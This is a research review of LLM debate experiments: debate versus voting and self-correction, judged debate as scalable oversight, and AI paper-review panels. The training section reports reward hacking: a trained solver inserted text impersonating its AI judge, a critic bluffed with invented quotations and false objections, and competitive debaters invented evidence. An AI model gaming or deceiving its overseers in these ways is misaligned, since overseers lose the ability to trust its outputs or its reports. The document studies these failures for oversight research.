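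In the counting model, debate leaves the average agent no better or worse, but it seems to have made Qwen less accurate at arithmetic. A single agent got 81% of the sums right, while a group that debated for three rounds and then voted got 67%.

### Revising alone, or after reading irrelevant text

Debate involves more attempts as well as more messages than a vote, so comparing the two cannot isolate what the messages contribute. Bertalanič and Fortuna separated the effect of messages from that of extra attempts in experiments with three small models. Ten agents each answered alone and then revised twice before a final vote. In the debate condition, the revision prompt included the agent's previous answer and the nine peers' answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning. The self-correction prompt had the same structure but omitted the peers' material. A third condition replaced the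 peers' reasoning with reasoning about unrelated problems.

GSM-Hard contains word problems with large numbers, and MMLU-Hard contains multiple-choice questions in physics, mathematics, logic, econometrics and accounting. Qwen answered 1,017 GSM-Hard problems, while the other rows of the table each use 100 questions. Every figure is an average over three runs.

| | Single answer | Debate | Irrelevant text | Self-correction | Tokens: debate / self-correction |
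|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% | 18,240 / 5,396 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% | 23,816 / 10,707 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% | 17,809 / 5,335 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% | 17,401 / 6,170 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 28,631 / 12,831 |
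| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% | 18,723 / 7,009 |

Debate scored below self-correction in all six rows and used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens. With Qwen and Ministral, the gap between debate and the better of the two controls was statistically significant on both tests. With Llama, the differences could be due to chance.

The most striking result is Ministral on GSM-Hard, where debate did worse than a single answer. The agents' vote was right on 27.7% of problems before any exchange, 18.3% after one revision and 20.7% after two. In the last revision, 70% of the agents that held a right answer gave it up. The agents did not converge on a shared answer, so this was not ordinary conformity. On average, 42% of a group agreed on its most common answer after debate, compared with 55% after self-correction. In 96 of the 100 cases where self-correction succeeded and debate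 failed, at least one agent had started with the right answer, and in 56 a majority had.

A limit on response length caused a similar collapse on the other test, MMLU-Hard. Bertalanič and Fortuna first capped responses there at 350 tokens. By the last round of debate, 82% of Ministral's responses hit the cap before stating an answer, and debate trailed self-correction by 26 points. Raising the cap to 1,024 tokens cut the gap to 3 points. The GSM-Hard runs kept the lower cap, but fewer than 1% of those responses lacked a usable answer, so unfinished responses don't explain the 20.7%.

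A debate prompt differs from a self-correction prompt in two ways. It contains a lot of text from other agents, and that text is about the question. The irrelevant-text condition helps to separate these effects by keeping the extra text but replacing its content with reasoning unrelated to the question. For Ministral on GSM-Hard, irrelevant text lowered accuracy from 48.3% to 31.3%, and relevant text lowered it to 20.7%. More than half of the loss therefore occurred even when the text was unrelated to the problem.

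If peers' arguments make debate useful, debate should at least beat irrelevant text, which here meant coherent solutions to other problems. It did so in only one row of six, by 1.3 points. The agents did follow their peers' messages. After debate on GSM-Hard, 73% of the Qwen agents held the answer that had been most common among their peers in the previous round. But this gained them nothing over reading the irrelevant text. Bertalanič and Fortuna point out, however, that solutions to other problems may teach useful steps, which could be why Qwen did slightly better with them than with no added text.

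Revision itself helped on GSM-Hard. Before revision, at least one of the ten Qwen agents was right on 39.7% of the problems, so no vote over those answers could have scored higher. Self-correction reached 61.0%. Part of this gain may come from the prompts, because the first prompt set a limit of four lines and the revision prompt did not. A single Qwen agent with instructions to work carefully and a higher length limit got 43.5% on GSM-Hard. On MMLU-Hard, it matched self-correction's 66.7% with only 619 tokens per question.

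### Consulting peers selectively

In all these debates, the agents exchanged messages on every question, including the easy ones. Yoa and colleagues proposed and tested a method in which an agent consults peers only when it is unsure. One peer attacks the agent's first answer and the agent revises. If it is still unsure, another peer offers support, and a third may act as an expert.

In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) control which messages each agent reads. After each round, a small network compares the agents' conclusions and reasoning and selects whose messages each agent will read next. A second network adjusts the randomness of each agent's response. The debating models stay unchanged.

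| Accuracy (tokens per question) | Single answer | Vote | Ordinary debate | Selective exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoa and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash, MATH-500 | 80.0% (700) | 86.4% (5,200) | 74.8% (11,800) | 87.2% (1,100) |
| Yoa and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini, hardest MATH problems | 79.8% (1,600) | 84.7% (11,700) | 86.4% (29,100) | 86.6% (2,600) |
| Wu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, four mathematics tests | 62.3% (1,500) | 65.2% (4,500) | 65.3% (33,500) | 72.3% (10,900) |
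| Wu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, four question-answering tests | 61.7% (800) | 68.2% (3,000) | 65.5% (24,300) | 73.7% (7,600) |

The saving in tokens is the stronger result for Yoa and colleagues. Their method beat a vote of seven on MATH-500 by only 0.8 points, or four problems out of 500. When they ran the whole method five times and took a vote, it scored 88.0%, a lead of eight problems over the ordinary vote for about the same number of tokens. They did not test an agent that tries again alone when unsure. Given how much self-correction achieved in the other experiment, some of the gain attributed to the peers may come from the second attempt.

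A model that consults peers only when in doubt also leaves its confident mistakes uncorrected. Across 2,000 answers, the model was right 85.5% of the time when it gave every word of its answer a probability of at least 99%, and 50.9% of the time when it gave at least one word a probability below 50%. Confidence is a useful signal, but about one in seven of the most confident answers was wrong and would never reach a peer.

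Wu and colleagues report a much larger lead over voting, of 7.1 points in mathematics and 5.5 in question answering. The biggest gain was on GSM-Hard, from 60.5% to 73.5%. Their method had an advantage over a plain vote, because its two networks were trained with rewards for correct final answers. The training questions came from different datasets than six of the eight tests, so the networks didn't just learn one test. Accuracy fell when agents read either none or all of their peers' messages, which suggests that the choice of messages mattered.

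When the experiment was repeated with two newer models, selective exchange beat ordinary debate by 13 points in mathematics with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and by 7 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. This comparison did not include voting. Ordinary debate had done no better than voting with Qwen3-8B, so it could be a weak baseline here.

### Different models and different links

Bertalanič and Fortuna tested whether different models help one another more than copies of the same model do. They tried two mixtures, each with five agents from one model and five from another, on 100 questions per test. On GSM-Hard, a mixture of Llama and Ministral scored 62.0% after debate and 50.0% after self-correction, while all-Llama and all-Ministral groups had scored 39.3% and 20.7% after debate. The mixture's 12-point advantage from debate over self-correction was the largest benefit from exchange in their study, but on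 MMLU-Hard the same mixture scored lower after debate (48.0%) than after self-correction (54.5%).

Mixed groups of Qwen and Llama agents scored only 33.7% on GSM-Hard after debate, compared with 58.8% for all-Qwen groups. Debate can't be the whole cause, because before any exchange at least one of the ten agents was right on just 19.3% of the problems, even though five of them were copies of Qwen, which gets 25.6% right by itself. Some other difference, perhaps in the sample of problems, must have lowered the score, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of mixing models.

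In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created variety from a single model by adding small random changes to its weights. They did this with Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, producing hundreds of slightly different versions, then chose four that together solved as many training questions as possible. Over five runs, debates among the chosen four modestly outperformed debates among copies of the original, by 1.5 points with Qwen and 2.0 with OLMo. A selection method that needed no answer key gained about 1 point with each.

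The number of peers each agent reads seems to affect token use more than accuracy. When Bertalanič and Fortuna had each Qwen agent read two, four or nine peers, accuracy on MMLU-Hard was 60.7%, 59.7% and 60.7%, while tokens per question rose from 7,854 to 17,401. Even with two peers, 77% of agents ended on the most common answer among the other agents.

*Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Han, Tan and colleagues, 2026) had seven agents judge whether 448 claims from a fact-checking site were true. Agents exchanged verdicts with two to six neighbours until all agreed or ten rounds had passed. When GPT-4o agents simply read each other's text, accuracy rose from 71% with two neighbours to 76% with six, and the average time to agreement fell from 6.9 rounds to 5.0. Total token use hardly changed because the better-connected groups stopped sooner. The paper reports standard errors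 "below 0.09", so they could be larger than the 5-point rise in accuracy.

Han and colleagues got better results by making the exchange more like a weighted vote, in which a formula, instead of the agents, combined the verdicts. The formula weighted each verdict by the agent's stated confidence. In the best setting, it also gave an agent's own verdict a weight of 0.75 and each neighbour's 0.25, so with six neighbours and equal confidence, the neighbours together still outweighed the agent two to one. This method raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 85% and cut token use from 9,800 to 7,200.

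### A right answer that others can recognise

One explanation for these mixed results is that exchange beats a vote when some agent already has the right answer and the others can recognise it. Zhao and colleagues turned this into a sum. Let $H$ be the share of questions on which at least one first answer is right but the vote is wrong, which they call recoverable headroom. Let $N$ be the share on which no first answer is right, and $V$ the share on which the vote is right. Then

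$$\text{gain over the vote} = H R + N I - V L,$$

where $R$ and $I$ are the fractions of the $H$ and $N$ questions that the group ends up getting right, and $L$ is the fraction of right votes that debate spoils.

In one test with 300 questions and four variants of Qwen3-4B, the initial vote was right on 217 questions. On another 35, at least one agent had the right answer but lost the vote, and debate corrected 16 of these. Debate also solved 2 questions that no agent had solved at first, but it changed 6 correct answers to wrong ones. The net gain was 12 questions, or 4 percentage points.

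The formula is true by definition, so it cannot confirm the explanation. It does suggest that gains from debate should be larger where headroom is larger. Across 20 combinations of team and test with Qwen3-4B, the correlation between headroom and gain was 0.77. Some of this correlation is automatic, because both quantities subtract the accuracy of the initial vote, and an unlucky vote makes both larger. Headroom also did not guarantee a gain. With OLMo on the MATH-500 problems, all four teams had between 3.3 and 6.3 points of headroom, but debate slightly lowered the accuracy of all four.

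Headroom can also overstate how much information a group has. If ten agents guessed at random on a question with four options, at least one would pick the right answer 94% of the time, even though none would have any information that could help the others.

To test whether agents recognise sound reasoning, Zhao and colleagues took saved debates that had begun with both right and wrong answers. They removed the stated answers from the peers' reasoning and showed an agent either correct reasoning or wrong reasoning of the same length. With both models and on both tests, correct reasoning moved the agent towards the right answer more than wrong reasoning moved it away. This is fairly direct evidence on whether agents give sound arguments extra weight, which is where the mathematical models differ. However, without any peer evidence the agents got only about a third of these questions right,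 so wrong reasoning may have had fewer correct answers to change.

A model that is easy to persuade is not necessarily good at recognising the truth. Three messages supporting the right answer raised OLMo's accuracy from 30% to 86% on one test and 88% on the other, while Qwen's rose only from 32% to 46% and from 38% to 42%. Yet the difference between the effects of correct and wrong reasoning was larger for Qwen. A model that follows every message would score well when all the messages are right, but Hao and colleagues found that GPT-4o groups gained nothing over self-correction when the messages were a mix of right and wrong.

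Full debates converted only part of the headroom into accuracy, as some correct minorities won the vote but others switched to wrong answers. Averaged over five tests and four kinds of team, Qwen's initial vote was right 76.1% of the time, and at least one agent was right 84.0% of the time. After three rounds, the vote was right 78.4% of the time, but at least one agent was right only 80.6% of the time.

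Zhao and colleagues also compared debates among four copies of the original model with a vote over 20 answers, to give both a similar budget. With Qwen, debate averaged 74.8% and voting 71.6%, but 2.5 of those 3.2 points came from a single 60-question subject about morality. With OLMo, debate averaged 60.1% and voting 58.2%, though debate was ahead on only four of the eight tests and behind on the rest. They did not test agents that revised their answers alone, so it is unclear how much the messages between agents contributed.

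The explanation also doesn't account for right answers that first appear during revision. After debate, the Qwen groups on GSM-Hard were right on 58.8% of the problems, at least 19 percentage points more than the share on which any agent started with the right answer. The groups can't have found the additional answers by recognising a peer's correct first attempt, and agents working alone found at least as many.

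In a small test by Bertalanič and Fortuna, debate helped on the benchmark where the first vote left more room for improvement. They used Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons at length before answering, on 100 questions from each of two benchmarks. On MMLU-Hard, the first vote was right on 86% of questions and at least one agent was right on 93%, which left 7 points of headroom. Debate raised the vote's accuracy to 90%. On GSM-Hard, the headroom was only 2 points, and debate lowered accuracy from 73% to 72%. Self-correction reached 87% on MMLU-Hard, so debate got about three more questions right, but it used 21,500 tokens per question, compared with 13,200 for self-correction.

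## Experiments with debate before a weaker judge

Experiments on judged debate measure how often the same weaker judge decides correctly with and without a debate, whereas the comparisons with voting took the agents' own answer as the output. Several disagreements among the judged-debate experiments arise because they use different baselines.

### What the judge has without a debate

The simplest baseline is a judge that answers the question alone. A debate could beat this baseline even if the debaters' opposition contributed nothing, because any message from a stronger model may contain something useful. Consultancy is a fairer comparison, in which a single expert argues unopposed for one answer and the judge may ask questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) introduced this baseline and assigned the expert the correct answer half the time, so a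 judge who always believed the expert would be right half the time.

In open consultancy, a model argues for the answer it chose itself, as it would in ordinary use. If that answer is right 70% of the time, a judge who always accepts it is also right 70% of the time, so debate has a much higher baseline to beat. In double consultancy, two experts argue for different answers without reading each other's arguments, so the judge sees both sides but no exchange between them.

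| Baseline | What the judge reads | What a debate adds |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | The question | Arguments from stronger models |
| Answer alone | The question and a proposed answer | Arguments about that answer |
| Consultancy | One expert's case for an assigned answer | An opponent |
| Open consultancy | One expert's case for its own answer | An opponent |
| Double consultancy | Two experts' cases, written separately | Replies |

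### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

The earliest experiments, in 2022, used questions about long passages. Debates of one or two turns did not make the judges more accurate, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Michael and colleagues had more success when the debaters could read the passage and the judge could not. Judges were then more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy when the debaters were people, but GPT-4 debaters did not give the same benefit. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the judges' errors under consultancy to experts who obscured the relevant evidence.

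In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters, again hiding the passage from the judge. Judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were more persuasive. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and made more mistakes as a result.

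Much of debate's success here probably comes from the judge being unable to read the passage. Suppose the question is whether a character left home before dawn. A consultant defending the wrong answer can leave out the sentence that settles it, but in a debate the opponent will quote it. Debate therefore works partly as a search of the text, and its advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too.

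In 2024, Kenton and colleagues extended the experiments to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, including tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. On those tasks, debate outperformed consultancy by a smaller margin and did not consistently outperform the judge answering alone. Quotations can supply facts the judge lacks, but they do little to help a judge who cannot follow a proof.

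The debaters in these experiments could argue more or less as they liked, whereas the protocols from complexity theory prescribe how to divide a claim. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) examine the looser style in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

### A critic for an answer the judge can see

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* returned to the harder setting with its simpler, single-critic form of debate. The proposer and the critic are copies of one strong model, and the critic may agree with the proposer's solution. After the critic gives its reasons, both write two more speeches, and a weaker judge labels the solution correct or incorrect. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which a model must work out the rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another.

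The baseline was open consultancy. The score was macro-F1, which averages the judge's performance on right solutions and on wrong ones. If 60% of the solutions are right, a judge that accepts every solution has an accuracy of 60% but a macro-F1 of only 37.5%.

Adding the critic raised macro-F1 by 14.0 points with Qwen3.5-122B debating and Qwen3.5-35B judging, by 14.0 with Gemini 3.1 Pro debating and Gemini 3 Flash judging, and by 15.7 with Claude Opus 4.6 debating and Opus 4.5 judging. The Qwen gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt. Two weaker pairs showed no clear effect. In the three pairs that benefited, the judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. This matters for training because rewarding a wrong solution teaches a model to produce more like it.

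*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a companion post by the same researchers, gives an example. A program had to build a tree with $n$ nodes so that the sizes of all its subtrees add up to a given number $s$. The proposer's program ruled out only values of $s$ below $n$. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample cases and accepted the program. The critic pointed out that the sum can never be less than $2n-1$. With three nodes, for instance, the smallest possible sum is $3+1+1=5$, but the program treated a sum of 3 as possible. The judge then had to check only this small claim rather than solve the whole problem. It rederived the bound, traced the three-node case and rejected the program.

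Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic wrote. Neither condition held for gpt-oss-120B and its judge, gpt-oss-20B. In a sample of correct verdicts, this judge did some checking of its own in 82% of those from consultancy but only 31% of those from debates. In one case, the critic correctly observed that a program failed when $n=0$, and the judge dismissed the objection by citing a special case for $n=0$ that was not in the program.

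Even where debate helped, the judge may have added little. In each of these pairs, the judge's score was within 3 points of the critic's own, so an overseer could have done about as well by taking the critic's verdict. The stronger Qwen judge's recall, roughly the share of solutions it labelled correctly, was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge mostly accepted the critic's verdict, despite instructions to check for itself. Some of the drop in recall is expected, because critics tend to be wrong on harder problems.

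### One critique or a conversation

To find out what the conversation contributed, the researchers removed every speech after the critic's first message. The full debates were long enough for the proposer to answer the objection and the critic to reply. The results below include three mathematics pairings that Elasky and colleagues added later.

| Macro-F1 of the judge (%) | Answer alone | Answer and its defence | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
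|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic: Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic: Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code: Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code: gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code: Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Mathematics: Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Mathematics: gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
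| Mathematics: Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

A single critique raised the score over the answer alone by 14 to 18.5 points in three rows and by 7 points in another, but had little effect in the remaining four. Adding rebuttals then changed the score by between −5.0 and +1.9 points. In the three pairs that benefited in the original paper, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases, so rebuttals could have changed its accuracy by at most 6 points in either direction.

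The table also shows that debate's advantage depends on the baseline. In mathematics, the judge scored 64.1 when given the stronger Qwen model's answer alone, but 53.5 when the model also defended that answer (consultancy). Debate therefore led consultancy by 15.5 points but the answer alone by only 4.9. With gpt-oss in mathematics, debate beat consultancy by 6.4 points but did not improve on the answer alone.

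A reader of the post objected that macro-F1 might overstate debate's advantage, because judges tend to accept nearly everything under consultancy and macro-F1 penalises this. Elasky and colleagues recalculated the results using accuracy, and debate still beat consultancy by 2.5 to 10.9 points in the five pairings where they had originally found a benefit.

On this evidence, the gain comes from having a second reader critique the solution, not from the back-and-forth that follows. The critic has to read the solution, so a bare statement that a peer disagrees would not have the same effect. But no one has to reply to the critic, and the judge could just as well read a saved copy of its message. More text from the proposer's side does not replace the critic, since on the programming tasks a second independent consultant did not close the gap to debate.

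This conclusion applies to a critic that was free to agree with the proposer and had no incentive to mislead anyone. The same reader said the arrangement "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", and Elasky and colleagues accepted that it was not adversarial. The theoretical case for rebuttals in debate depends on the possibility that opponents may be lying.

### Debaters who have to take opposite sides

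*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) compared competitive and friendlier debates about whether responses by an older model, GPT-4, contained a mistake. In the competitive version, one debater had to argue that there was a mistake and the other that there was not. In the consensus version, the debaters tried to agree. In the collaborative version, they supplied evidence the other had missed and conceded good points. When a protocol used a judge, it was the same model as the first debater, so the experiment tested ways of debating more than oversight by a weaker judge.

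The main score, F2, combines precision and recall but gives recall more weight, so a missed error lowers the score more than a false alarm does. Alone, GPT-4o-mini scored 82.2% and Llama-3.1-70B 81.7%. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the pair scored 56.4% in competitive debate, 85.0% when seeking consensus and 86.3% when collaborating. When GPT-4o-mini was paired with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, the score fell to 24.9% in competitive debate but was 82.1% in collaboration, about the same as GPT-4o-mini alone.

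Over ten further runs, collaboration beat the better single model by 2.6 and 2.1 points with the two arrangements of GPT-4o-mini and Llama. These gains are modest, and F2 favors models that flag many responses. If half of the responses contained errors, flagging every response would give an F2 of 83%. Competition lowered scores much more than collaboration raised them, and the drop also appears in F1, which weights precision and recall equally.

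Competitive debaters invented evidence, misread the task's requirements in their own favour and made overconfident claims. More rounds made their debates worse but hardly affected the collaborative ones. The collaborative version skipped the debate whenever both models already agreed, which exaggerates the gap between the designs. Competitive debate scored higher when given the same rule, but still scored below collaborative debate.

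Chen and colleagues explain the failure with a game. Debaters have no reason to write anything informative for a judge who ignores them, and the judge is right to ignore debaters who write nothing informative. Competitive debate can always settle into this state, so competition alone doesn't guarantee improvement. Chen and colleagues also prove that collaboration does at least as well as competition. But the proof compares the worst stable outcome of competition with the best stable outcome of collaboration. It also assumes that collaborating debaters aim to inform the judge, and prompting a model to collaborate may not give it that aim.

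### Settling the disagreement before the judge decides

In *disagreement resolution*, the models try to find out who is right instead of trying to win. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, based the method on human mediation. Their experiment worked like this:

1. Two strong models, called consultants, answered a difficult multiple-choice question separately. The researchers kept the question only if exactly one of them was right.
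2. Each consultant read the other's argument and identified the crux, meaning the premise or step on which the disagreement depended.
3. Each then stated its confidence, kept its answer or adopted the other's, and wrote a new argument.
4. The consultants repeated the last two steps until they agreed or had taken five turns. A weaker judge read the exchange and gave the final answer.

The 620 questions came from three expert-level tests, and the judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. In the comparison debates, the consultants had to keep defending their first answers.

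| Average accuracy | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% |
| Better consultant's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% |

Over both pairs, judges averaged 62.1% accuracy with resolution and 49.2% with debate. Exactly one consultant was right, so choosing between their answers at random would give 50% accuracy, and debate therefore gave these judges almost no help. With both pairs, judges did better with double consultancy, where the two arguments were separate, than with debate, where the arguments answered each other.

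Cooperative replies gave different results. With GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, resolution beat double consultancy by 13.0 points and the better consultant's first answers by 2.7. This is some of the clearest evidence in these experiments that an exchange can add something to separate arguments. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, though, resolution scored 2.8 points below double consultancy. GPT-4o adopted its partner's answer in 86% of its moves, replacing a wrong answer with the right one in 50% of its moves and a right answer with a wrong one in 36%. The result therefore depended mostly on Claude.

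The judge had very little influence on the answers. The consultants agreed in at least 96% of cases, and Jiang and colleagues report that the judge accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. When the consultants agreed on a wrong answer, which they call an agreement trap, the judge approved it. In effect, disagreement resolution is cooperative debate with a judge added at the end, and it carries the same risk of unanimous error.

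Resolution seems to suit weak judges best. With GPT-4o and Claude as consultants, it was 6.3 points ahead of debate for the weakest judges, but debate was about 3 to 4 points ahead for stronger judges, who can learn from disputes that weaker judges cannot follow.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants are honest, and they consider debate equally vulnerable to dishonesty. However, if a dishonest consultant persuades its partner, the judge hears no opposing argument, whereas in debate the partner must keep arguing.

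### People as judges

Michael and colleagues' judges had no strong opinions about the passages. Carro and colleagues instead chose subjects that people could easily be wrong about at the start, such as whether supersonic passenger aircraft ever existed. They recruited 507 people for five conditions, and about half the people in each condition held a false belief about the subject. In the main debate condition, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

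Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. The gain from debate is unlikely to be due to chance. But the debate group started lower, and the 9-point difference in final accuracy between the groups could easily be due to chance given their size.

Combining several people's verdicts helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and weighted each vote by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% after they read the debate and 62.2% after they discussed it.

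Debate had mixed effects on AI judges' accuracy. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance, and the small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. On claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that AI judges prompted with human backgrounds and beliefs were more accurate than people after a debate, at 78.5% compared with 70.1%.

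Carro and colleagues also had panels of seven AI judges discuss their verdicts after a debate. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% when the panel mixed different models. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be chance. In these identical panels, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while judges in a wrong minority corrected theirs 8.6% of the time. In mixed panels, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. The prompts had assigned these judges true or false beliefs, so the rates may differ for judges with beliefs of their own. The judges in mixed panels also had different invented personal backgrounds, so the mix of models may not be the only cause of the difference between panels.

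### Training, and critics that bluff

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, so a speech that does not change the judge's verdict in one debate could still affect what a model learns. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that judges answered reading questions more accurately when the debaters had trained to win. Training consultants to persuade did not improve judges' accuracy.

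Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied reward hacking, a common problem in training with an AI judge, where a model learns to get high marks from the judge without doing the task better. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, called Alice, solved mathematics problems, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged whether its final answers were right. In the debate version, the same model also played a second role, Bob, and criticised each solution before the judge voted. Alice's reward was the share of the judge's votes in its favour, and Bob's was the remaining share.

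Without Bob, the judge's verdicts became steadily less reliable. Alice learned to insert text that impersonated the judge, and was doing so in about 90% of her solutions 30% of the way through training. Her accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training with the answer key reached 77.3%. The stability with Bob matters more than the two-point higher peak, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

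One critique per solution was enough to produce this benefit. In preliminary tests with the ordinary judge, letting Alice reply did not help further, which matches the results on untrained models. But when the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than fifty words, training worked best with a critique and a reply, less well with a critique alone, and worst with neither.

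Bob's critiques suggest why the reply mattered. Facing the weakened judge, he mostly bluffed, making up quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claiming that she had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. When Alice could reply, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics, and her accuracy nearly matched what she achieved with the ordinary judge and a single critique. This is the best evidence that rebuttals are useful against a dishonest critic, at least when the judge cannot check the criticism. But Alice also learned to use bold type, capitals and accusations in her replies.

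Bob could also do harm. In early tests without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit his critiques to 50 to 150 words, which also restricts how well he can explain a subtle error. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to exploit the judge with false objections.

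In preliminary tests, critics that did not learn during training were no better than no critic. Alice and Bob may therefore be responding to each other over the course of training, even when each debate contains only one critique. As Alice learns new ways to mislead the judge, Bob can learn to point them out, which a fixed set of recorded critiques could not do.

These were mathematics problems with known answers, and a judge may find it harder to separate a sound argument from a persuasive one on questions without them. Even on these problems, persuading a judge of the truth was difficult. Bob learned to classify solutions accurately when Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train him as a judge, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for bringing the weaker judge to the correct verdict.

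## Tests of AI reviewers on research papers and planted errors

In the judged debates, a critic attacked one answer and a judge accepted or rejected the answer. A research paper contains many claims, any of which may be wrong, so conferences ask several people to read it and let the author respond. AI peer review follows much the same steps.

| Step | Who writes | What the writer has read |
|---|---|---|
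| Draft | The author | The author's own material |
| Independent review | Each reviewer | The draft, but no other review |
| Reply (rebuttal) | The author | All the reviews |
| Discussion | The reviewers | The draft, the reply and one another's reviews |
| Verdict | An area chair, who oversees the paper | Everything above |
| Revision | The author | The reviews and the verdict |

Reviewers usually see one another's reviews only after writing their own, so two reviewers who name the same fault in their first reports have found it independently, whereas after discussion one may have taken it from the other. Reading the other reports can also lead a reviewer to drop a mistaken objection, or a correct one that nobody else raised.

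### A panel that discusses its own comments

RoundtableReview, which Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Discuss More, Comment Less*, is a panel of AI reviewers for papers that other AI systems have written. It works like this:

1. A program sorts the paper's content into eight parts by function, such as motivation, method, evidence and risks.
2. Six reviewers each write up to three comments without seeing the others'. All six are copies of one model, GLM-5.2, with different roles and different sources to search, such as survey papers, patents or code repositories.
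3. Each reviewer labels the others' comments as "agreement", "needs improvement" or "disagreement", with reasons for the last two. The system discards any comment that at least three of the five other reviewers oppose.
4. The reviewer who wrote a surviving comment reads the feedback and keeps, rewrites or withdraws it.
5. The other reviewers vote on what remains, with some votes weighing more than others.
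6. A chair that took no part in the earlier steps merges the approved comments into three to six recommendations, and the writing system revises the paper.

Steps 3 to 5 are a short live exchange in which an objection goes to the reviewer it concerns and the objector votes on the reworded comment. The paper's author cannot reply. Each reviewer may agree with at most five comments and must disagree with at least three, and the system changes labels to meet these quotas, so a "disagreement" may come from the quota rather than from a fault in the comment.

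The test used 40 AI-written papers. Two writing systems, ARIS and PaperOrchestra, revised their drafts in response to the reviews, and three AI judges compared each draft with its revision. When the revisions were based on RoundtableReview's reviews, the judges preferred the revision overall for 87.5% to 97.5% of papers, the highest rate of the three review methods in every setting. RoundtableReview's panel gave about four comments per paper, while GLM-5.2 reviewing alone gave 15 to 18.

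The advantage is much less clear when judges compare the revised papers directly. With ARIS, two of the three judges more often preferred the papers revised after GLM-5.2's single long review, and the third was evenly split. With PaperOrchestra, two judges preferred the papers revised after the panel's review, and one preferred those revised after the single review. A discussion among six copies of a model therefore did not reliably beat one copy working alone. Three people who compared revisions of six papers favoured the panel, but their agreement was only slightly above chance, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.087 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

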